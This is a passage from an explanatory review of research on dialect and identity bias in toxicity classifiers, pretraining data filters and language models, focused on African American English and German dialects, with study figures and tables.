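| Activists' labels, sexism | 2.3 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 34.9 / 29.0 |
| Hatebase, hate speech | 4.9 / 1.9 | 57.8 / 64.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Hatebase, offensive | 17.3 / 6.5 | 41.8 / 34.7 | 98.8 / 99.1 |
| Harassment set, harassment | 3.2 / 2.3 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 9.9 / 9.1 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1 / 6.1 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 7.4 / 2.7 |
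| Founta, abusive | 17.8 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 96.8 |

Across all tweets, every classifier in the table flagged black-aligned tweets more often, by factors of 1.4 to 2.7, except for one result in the other direction: Waseem and Hovy's "racism" label, which their classifier gave to almost no tweets from either group. The activists' labels still led to black-aligned tweets being flagged for sexism nearly twice as often, so hiring annotators who know about discrimination did not remove the problem.

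Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities mostly persist among tweets with the same keyword, though they are usually smaller. That is fair for the sexism labels. For the Hatebase and Founta sets, however, nearly every tweet with either keyword received one of the two bad labels, whichever group it came from. The word alone was enough to get a tweet flagged, so the combined rate could hardly differ between groups. The severity of the label did differ. White-aligned tweets with the n-word received the harsher label slightly more often, but the Founta classifier labelled black-aligned tweets with "bitch" hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

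### Profanity and topic

The Hatebase classifier gave one of its two bad labels to 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets. Some of this gap may reflect swearing, which a platform with a rule against swearing should expect a classifier to flag. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words could account for at most about a quarter of the 14-point gap. Other swear words could account for more of it.

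Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swearing in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained newer models on the Hatebase and Founta datasets, took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words, and replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning. The share of tweets that the Hatebase model classified as offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta model, the share classified as "hateful" fell from 28% to 5%, and the share classified as "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%. Swearing clearly had a large effect, but tweets with typical AAE verb forms had about the same rates as AAE tweets in general. The word replacement was imperfect, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed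 the direction of the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on which replacement words were used.

Spelling alone can also raise a score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, report that Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. They ran six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube reviews and two sets of spoken interviews, and counted the AAE expressions in each text using a dictionary of Black speech. In most settings, texts with more AAE expressions got worse scores, even after controlling for grammar and the kinds of words used. They also compared statements with similar meanings, which was the closest they came to controlling for topic, and in several cases found worse scores for the African American speakers. The differences were smaller in the interviews than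 online.

Profanity explains a large part of the gap in tweets that contain it, but probably not all of the gap elsewhere. The objection also depends on counting these words as profanity. In their experiment, Harris and colleagues counted replacing the n-word with "man" as removing a swear word, although the two are nearly interchangeable to many AAE speakers.

### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators who give harsh labels differ from those who don't. They had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English (AAE) and five that were merely vulgar. The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. In a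 second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each.

The effect was strong for the anti-Black posts, which people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that the belief scores account for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the ratings. A team that recruits annotators without asking about their views could therefore train a model that misses a good deal of racism.

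Later papers often present the finding about AAE as if it were as firm as this one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, for example, reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. In the larger study, that correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and it applied only to ratings of how racist the posts were. No belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive annotators found the posts. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swear words and slurs, conservative and traditionalist annotators rated these posts as more offensive, but the link with racist beliefs fell just short of significance.

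Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the African American English (AAE) posts, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The test was narrow, using only five posts, none with swear words, but the result counts against the idea that a team can correct AAE labels simply by hiring Black annotators.

The study also compared people's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of people who held fewer (r = 0.17). The difference was not quite significant, and Sap and colleagues call this comparison a pilot.

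### Whose judgement should set the label

All these studies call some labels wrong, which requires a view about whose judgement is right. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language software, points out that papers on AAE use "racial bias" to mean different things. Much of the disagreement is about whether to go by the judgement of the average reader, the people a post is about, or the community its author belongs to.

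One reason to label posts as the average reader would judge them is that strangers read them, and a word that puts many readers off may drive them out of a discussion whatever its author meant. But annotators are not a representative sample of readers. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta set were in Venezuela, and in Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment about 75% of the workers were white. Majority voting further reduces the influence of small groups. In the 2021 study, which recruited for diversity, 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so a random panel of five people from that pool would have a Black majority less than 2% of the time.

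Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue that labels should reflect the judgements of the people a post is about. For *ModelCitizens*, they recruited 828 annotators to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed, it was more often the outsiders who called the post toxic, but for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Existing moderation tools matched the group members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

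Suvarna and colleagues treat insiders' labels as the gold standard, and a classifier they trained on those labels beat the best existing tool by 5.5%. The classifier was also tested against insiders' labels, so the result shows that a model can learn a group's view but leaves open whether that view should decide the label. The posts were also machine-generated, so none was written in a person's own dialect.

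With AAE, the speaker's community may be the more natural authority, since its members know what the words mean among themselves. Critics of the Hatebase set took this position in 2018, arguing that its annotators should never have labelled the n-word offensive because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues accept that a platform shouldn't punish African Americans for using the word, but ask what it should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. As with the rap lyrics from Chicago, a label based on the text alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

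The speaker's community and the target can also disagree about whether a post is abusive. Harris and colleagues point out that some abuse of Black women, or of gay or disabled Black people, comes from within the Black community. Labels that always treated ambiguous posts in African American English as harmless would miss some of this abuse.

Annotator research from 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to treat any community as having a single view. *Data Caricatures* (2025) studied African American language in training text. Its annotators largely agreed on whether a text was in the dialect (κ = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but barely agreed on whether the dialect's use was appropriate (0.19). Their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a similar argument about reclaimed slurs, and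 rejects both consensus labels and a simple division into insiders and outsiders. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) interprets the differences between white annotators and annotators of colour as differences in which cues go with a high hate rating, and warns against treating them as fixed traits of a racial group.

These results weaken the claim that a dataset has one correct set of labels that better annotators would find. Annotators still need to understand the text, however. Teams can address this without settling whether a single correct set exists, and some now try. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, the researchers trained native speakers and put another native speaker in charge of quality for each language, partly because the usual crowdsourcing sites had no suitable workers. They still settled most labels by majority vote. *ToxiREX*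 (2026) follows another recommendation from *Annotators with Attitudes* by publishing its annotators' backgrounds. They were mostly university students and staff. Several said they had never been the target of toxic language, while one of the Spanish annotators reported extensive experience of it. Researchers can also model the disagreement itself instead of settling it by vote.

Some teams now replace human annotators with language models, which are cheaper but don't avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in AAE and SAE. All 19 rated the AAE texts as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The average gap in toxicity (0.09) was much smaller than the gap in professional tone (0.77), but because almost all the models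 shared it, combining several models' ratings would do little to cancel it out.

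## What filters remove from web text

Annotators' labels also affect text that no annotator reads. Many moderation models start from a language model pretrained on a corpus far too large for people to label. Developers filter the raw web text for this corpus with word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. If these filters discard one group's writing more often than another's, the model learns from less of the first group's writing before anyone trains it to moderate.

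### From a web crawl to a corpus

Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages copied from the web. Google researchers built one of them, C4, from the April 2019 snapshot and used it to train a model called T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 before and after filtering to find out what the filters had removed.

The snapshot held 1.1 billion pages in English. C4's rules deleted lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that language-detection software rated less than 99% likely to be in English. The rules left 395 million pages without the word blocklist and 365 million with it.

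Even the simplest of these rules can favour some writers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language detection is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so the usual pipeline effectively filters them out. The sources are also uneven. In a sample of C4's web addresses, 51.3% were hosted in the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites use hosts abroad, so these figures are a rough guide to where the writers live.

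Newer pipelines often add a quality classifier and remove much more text. The full pipeline for one recent corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1% of its starting text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026).

### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter, like the simplest automated moderators, discards any page that contains a word on its list. C4's list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains "porn", "sex" and slurs, including the n-word with a final "a".

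The blocklist filter discards every page that contains a listed word, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. The 30 million pages it removed averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the pages it kept, so it removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text.

Much of the text removed from C4 was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that named a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages with the other identity terms they checked. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be harmless. Most of those pages were therefore the kind C4's builders wanted to remove, but the harmless ones included discussions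 of same-sex marriage, which a moderation model needs to recognise as ordinary speech.

The dialect gap was larger. Using the dialect classifier of Blodgett and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 42% of AAE pages, 32% of Hispanic-aligned pages and 6.2% of white-aligned pages. If *r* is the share of a group's pages that a filter removes, the filter multiplies the ratio of AAE to white-aligned pages by

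(1 − *r*(AAE)) / (1 − *r*(white)) = 0.58 / 0.938 = 0.62.

This agrees with later counts in *Data Caricatures*, which found AAE in 0.11% of C4's pages without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The blocklist cut AAE's share by about a third, but AAE was already scarce before the filtering.

Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists altogether, because a word's meaning depends on who uses it and where. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many uses of "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, all of them about dogs or other animals. Blocklists also miss simple respellings such as "fuk", which is still in C4.

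### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier usually learns from two piles of text. The first contains sources that its developers consider good, such as Wikipedia and published books, and the second contains random web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a logistic regression, which gives every word or short phrase a weight and turns the weighted sum *z* for a page into a score:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

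The filter gives a phrase a positive weight if it helps identify text from the chosen sources. Nobody rates any page for quality, so the score measures how closely a page resembles those sources.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter to find out whose writing it favors. Their examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText is narrow, because 1% of its websites supply 75% of its documents, and British and American news outlets are among the largest sources. They then used the filter to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data.

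Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher quality scores. Each factor had a modest effect with the others held constant. A 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of a county's population was associated with an average score one point higher, as was a doubling of local home values. A school was estimated to score about 8.5 points higher than another if its county was 60 percentage points more urban, its area's share of graduates was 40 points higher and homes there cost four times as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

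The subject of a student's writing affected the filter's score more than the wealth of the student's district. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. It gives higher scores to formal writing about public subjects, and wealthier schools produce somewhat more of it.

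The choice of reference text can introduce other accidental preferences. GPT-3's filter favoured long documents, while a classifier with a different reference set, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), favoured short ones. The paper finds that such classifiers help mainly by discarding the worst text, not because the text they keep resembles the reference set. If so, developers could get much of the benefit from a looser filter that keeps more writing that is unusual but usable.

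### African American English in twelve corpora

The school newspaper results show a preference for certain places and subjects but don't measure dialect. *Data Caricatures* ran Blodgett's classifier on 12 public pretraining corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely label. The table lists some of the corpora and one prominent part of each one's selection method.

| Corpus | Selection method | Share of documents labelled AAE |
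|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Few filters, with more left to the user | 0.18% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Blacklist of web addresses | 0.12% |
| C4 | Word blocklist | 0.07% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | Classifier for text like Wikipedia | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational content | 0.0009% |

The researchers included FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because they expected educational text to contain almost no AAE. Among the other corpora, the share of documents containing AAE was as low as 0.007%, or seven in every 100,000. The researchers compare these figures with the US population, which is a demanding standard because many AAE speakers write web pages in SAE. The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 is a fairer comparison. Its share of AAE is up to 25 times that of the more strictly filtered general corpora, although the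 corpora also differ in their sources.

The researchers used 16 language, toxicity and quality filters to score about 235,000 AAE documents from RedPajama-v2 and as many in SAE. Thirteen filters gave AAE documents lower scores on average, making those filters more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, but the corpus built to resemble Wikipedia has one of the lowest shares of AAE in the table. Average filter scores therefore cannot fully explain what ends up in a corpus.

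All these numbers depend on a classifier trained on tweets, which works poorly on web pages. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 texts it had labelled AAE. The table shows how often they found features of the dialect, grouped by the probability the classifier had assigned.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Texts in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
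| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more than half the time in every confidence band, and most often in the highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Even among the C4 texts with real features of African American English (AAE), the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

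Because of these errors, AAE is probably even scarcer than the count indicates, provided the classifier misses few real examples. The errors are more damaging to the claim about filters. The test of the 16 filters used only documents that the classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAE, and readers of C4 confirmed fewer than a third of the documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" in that test was something else, and some of it was junk that a good filter should remove. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter on average than the SAE ones, and length alone can change a quality score. The blocklist result has the same weakness, although a list that contains a word many AAE speakers use casually is likely to remove some genuine AAE.

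The researchers also ran the filters on more reliable examples of AAE. Eleven of the 16 filters rated conversation transcripts above song lyrics and tweets. This suggests that everyday AAE fares better than the main result implies, but the experiment had no matching SAE transcripts, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

### Mentions of women and men

Filters also affect which people the text is about. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to removing harmful text, from word lists to a company's unpublished safety policy. Several reports on major models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful text from the pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier also note that recent reports tend to disclose less than those from a few years earlier.

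They then tested seven filters on five Common Crawl samples, each with about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
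|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Word list from Hatebase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check, an open-source classifier | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

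Within each origin group, both word lists removed a larger share of women's mentions than of men's. Two of the toxicity classifiers did the same, while Perspective showed little difference between the two. The quality filters removed a larger share of men's mentions. Whether filtering removes more of women's or men's mentions therefore depends on the filter.

The word lists have only a small effect on the final gender balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. C4's list lowers this to 21.2% and the OpenWebText filter raises it to 24.7%, as calculated from the table. The shortage of women in the original text is a much bigger problem than anything these filters add, although this test discarded only sentences, while C4 discards whole pages. Some of the removals were also intentional. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers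 removed most often was pornographic actor.

The quality filters did little to remove abusive text. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The toxicity filters also disagreed with each other, so a developer's choice of filter determines which text is treated as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels.

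The study counts only mentions of people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and a person mentioned in a text is not necessarily its author. Its results don't cover dialect or how private individuals write.

### How old labels select new text

Some filters carry earlier annotators' judgements into new corpora. Dolma's toxicity filter was trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled. If those labels associate an identity term or a dialect with abuse, the filter will tend to remove harmless pages that contain it. The next language model is then trained on fewer harmless examples, and a moderation classifier built on that model starts with less information about how people normally use the term or dialect. If developers use this classifier to filter another corpus, the bias passes into that corpus too.

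Language models can now supply the labels as well. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned what counts as educational from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Arnett and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier for web text did badly on old books and newspapers, where it reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army". They replaced it with one that learned from Llama 3.1's labels, after checking several models against human judgements of only 15 passages. They used a model because people could not have labelled two million texts. But in tests described in the previous section, language models rated AAE texts as less professional and their writers as less educated. A filter trained on such ratings could discard AAE even if no human annotator had mislabelled it.

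The harm from the loop depends on how much text the filter removes. The invented system in the first section has error rates of 15% for permitted AAE posts and 5% for permitted SAE posts. A filter with the same rates would reduce the ratio of harmless AAE to harmless SAE by about a tenth (0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89). Developers usually start each new model from a fresh crawl of the web, so the loss does not automatically grow from one model to the next. It grows if the new filter is more skewed than the old one, or if more of the text on the web comes from earlier models.

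Dolma's toxicity filter uses old labels to select new text, yet Dolma's share of AAE is among the highest of the 12 corpora. Its builders had tested the filter on several English dialects, which few other teams have done. Toxicity classifiers with high thresholds also remove very little text, as the table of mentions shows. Each link in the loop is plausible, and there is evidence for several, but these studies do not trace one set of labels through the whole loop. Strict quality filters are probably the larger cause of the loss of dialect text.

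### What filtering gains and costs

Developers filter training data because it makes models less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained the same model on C4 and on three versions of C4 without the pages that had high Perspective scores. They had each model continue the openings of toxic texts, 25 times per opening. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 87% for the model trained on ordinary C4 and 41% for the one with the strictest filter. They used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the results, which could exaggerate the improvement, but human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

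The strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05, which was 78% of C4. Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, so most of the discarded pages were harmless by Perspective's standard. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods of reducing toxicity made the models worse at predicting text in general, and especially text by and about marginalised groups. Checking the model's output with a separate classifier lowered the 87% to 31% without removing any training text. This does not solve the problem, because the output classifier can have the same skew.

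Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the loss for dialects. They did not filter a corpus. They took GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and made it less toxic after pretraining with methods that relied on labelled comments. They measured the damage by perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(word)),

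where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word in turn. When perplexity doubles, the model gives each word half the probability it did before, on a geometric average. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. With another, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE went from about three times its level on white-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. No developer would release a model in that state, but the gap widened steadily as the researchers turned the setting up. Part of the general loss came from training on comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute the unequal part to the skewed toxicity labels.

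Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models on differently filtered text and then trained them further on specific tasks, including toxicity detection. Quality filters improved nearly all the results. A filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average question-answering score by 1.2%. Quality filtering also improved toxicity detection by about 2%, but it made the models more likely to write toxic text, which gives developers of moderation software a further reason for caution. The increase in toxic text fits the study's finding that quality classifiers often rate toxic documents, especially books, as well written.

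Toxicity filters had the opposite effect. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic language but were the worst at detecting it. They also did worse at question answering. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because they had less training text, but a toxicity filter that kept 76% of C4 lowered the question-answering score by 2.0%, while the quality filter raised it and kept slightly less text. The kind of text removed must therefore matter as well as the amount.

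The best results on every detection dataset came from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages. A company that builds a chatbot and a moderation model from the same pretrained model therefore faces a conflict, because filtering out toxic pages keeps the chatbot polite but makes the moderation model worse at recognising abuse.

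## What language models learn from skewed text

Before a pretrained language model is used for moderation, developers usually train it further on labelled posts, which could erase a skew it learned from the earlier text. One experiment tested this for political skew by training copies of a model on different pretraining text and then on the same labelled examples. Research on dialect has mostly examined finished models, whose pretraining text the researchers did not control.

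### From partisan text to hate speech detection

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, started with RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text. They trained four copies of it further, each on a different collection: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size. The researchers had first removed text that a hate speech classifier flagged, so the copies differed mainly in the ordinary opinions and reporting they had learned from.

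To check whether the political leaning had carried over, the researchers used the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they had each copy fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved the social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Critics call the questionnaire's statements vague and its scoring unclear, but the next step does not depend on it.

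The researchers then trained every copy to detect hate speech, using the same labelled posts. Overall, the copies did about equally well. On one of the two test sets, their balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful posts and on harmless ones) ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%. They differed more on hate speech aimed at particular groups. The table shows each copy's score, in per cent, for six groups.

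| Target | News, left | Reddit, left | News, right | Reddit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning copies of the model were better than either right-leaning copy at detecting hate aimed at Black, LGBTQ+ and Latino people. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-leaning copies tend to be better at detecting hate aimed at dominant groups such as men and white people, but their results support this less well. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit forums scored lowest of the four for men, and the two copies trained on news scored almost the same for white people.

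Most of the gaps are only one or two points, and the scores for individual groups come without margins of error. Even so, a fall in the score for Black people from 89.9% to 88.0% increases the shortfall from a perfect score by nearly a fifth. Individual posts show the same pattern. Both right-leaning copies missed a post complaining about "race mixing with asians", while both left-leaning copies missed a joke about priests abusing children, which the dataset counts as hate against Christians.

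The researchers repeated the experiment with misinformation, using items fact-checked by PolitiFact. Left-leaning copies flagged more of the false items from right-leaning outlets and fewer of those from CNN and The New York Times. Right-leaning copies did the reverse. Overall scores also differed more this time, from 88.6% for the copy trained on left-leaning news to 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums.

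The labels, settings and starting model were the same, so these differences must come from the added text or from chance. The experiment is good evidence that later training does not fully erase a skew in pretraining text, even when that text contains little open hate. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because RoBERTa is a small, old model and each copy learned from text with a single political leaning just before it learned from the labels. The same articles scattered through a huge mixed corpus would probably have less influence.

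### Overt and covert prejudice

Much of the evidence on dialect comes from matched-guise experiments, which linguists have used since the 1960s. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE with SAE translations, put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

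The association between an adjective *x* and AAE is the average, over all the pairs, of

ln [P(*x*, given the AAE version) / P(*x*, given the SAE version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the SAE version, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. An adjective that is equally likely after both contributes zero. The sentences never mention race, so Hofmann and colleagues call the negative associations covert prejudice. They measured overt prejudice by asking the models about African Americans directly.

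Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 linked African Americans most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It linked African American English (AAE) most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers compared such lists with four studies of Americans' racial stereotypes, published between 1933 and 2012. The models' covert associations, those with AAE, were more negative than the stereotypes in any of these studies, and closest to those of 1933.

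The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The models tended to match AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and SAE speakers with jobs such as professor or economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAE and 62.1% with SAE. When the prompt specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE.

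Larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. Training on human preferences also reduced overt prejudice but not covert prejudice. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the overt adjectives averaged −0.2 for GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.0 for its successor GPT-3.5, which did. The covert adjectives averaged about −1 for both.

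*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* reports a similar split in newer models. All 19 models tested were slightly more likely to call a person hireable when a biography had a typically Black name rather than a typically white one. But all 19 were less likely to call a writer hireable when the same text was written in AAE rather than SAE, and this gap was about ten times as large. The study suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see.

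Hofmann and colleagues explain covert prejudice in much the same way. Web text contains both open racism and mockery of AAE. Developers filter out much of the open racism and train models not to repeat it, but they rarely check for prejudice about dialect. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the training text as Feng and colleagues did, so they have not shown that mockery of AAE, or any other kind of text, causes the prejudice.

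### Swearing and formality in the paired tweets

The paired tweets are a weak point in this research. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined how crowd-workers produced the SAE versions. The workers were told to correct punctuation, replace abbreviations such as "lol" and delete emoticons, which made the SAE versions more formal. They also removed many swear words, although they were told to keep all except the n-word. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE version contains more swear words than the SAE version. A model might therefore link AAE with "rude" partly because of the swearing.

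That can't be the whole explanation, because Hofmann and colleagues also tested individual features of AAE, including habitual "be" and "finna", and each one strengthened the stereotypes. They found that a general bias against dialects or departures from SAE could not adequately explain the results. But the size of the effect in the paired tweets remains uncertain, and several later studies use the same pairs.

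### German dialects

A German study avoids most of this problem because its texts come from Wikipedia, which has editions in several regional dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 50 articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. They then showed ten models a dialect text and its translation as the work of two writers, and asked which writer each of ten adjectives suited. The bias score for a trait such as "uneducated" is

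(share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated") + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated") − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1. If every adjective goes to the stereotypical writer, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and if the choices are random, it is about 0. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated". In a second task, the models chose which writer to recommend for a job, a house or a workshop, and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for matching the dialect writer with the job that needed less education. The format probably makes the scores more extreme, because a model with only a slight preference can still pick the same writer every time.

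Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in the adjective task the models more often linked them with unfriendliness. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. To test whether the models were only reacting to odd spelling, Bui and colleagues randomly corrupted half the words in the standard German texts. For nearly every trait, dialect produced more bias than the corrupted text.

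The study differs from Hofmann's in one finding. When Bui and colleagues replaced the texts with a plain statement that one writer uses a dialect, the bias usually grew. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the same for AAE when three models rated the paired tweets on 12 traits. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the other two studies named a way of speaking, so the results are compatible if developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

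Text about dialects may also matter as much as text written in them. Carolin Holtermann, who co-led the German study, points out in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) that a model trained on web text can learn what other people write about dialect speakers. Adding more dialect text to the training data would not remove those remarks.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that the bias against AAE was stronger when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. This could matter for moderation systems that rank posts for human review, although a real queue would rarely contain two versions of the same message.

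### Looking for the source of the "dialect tax"

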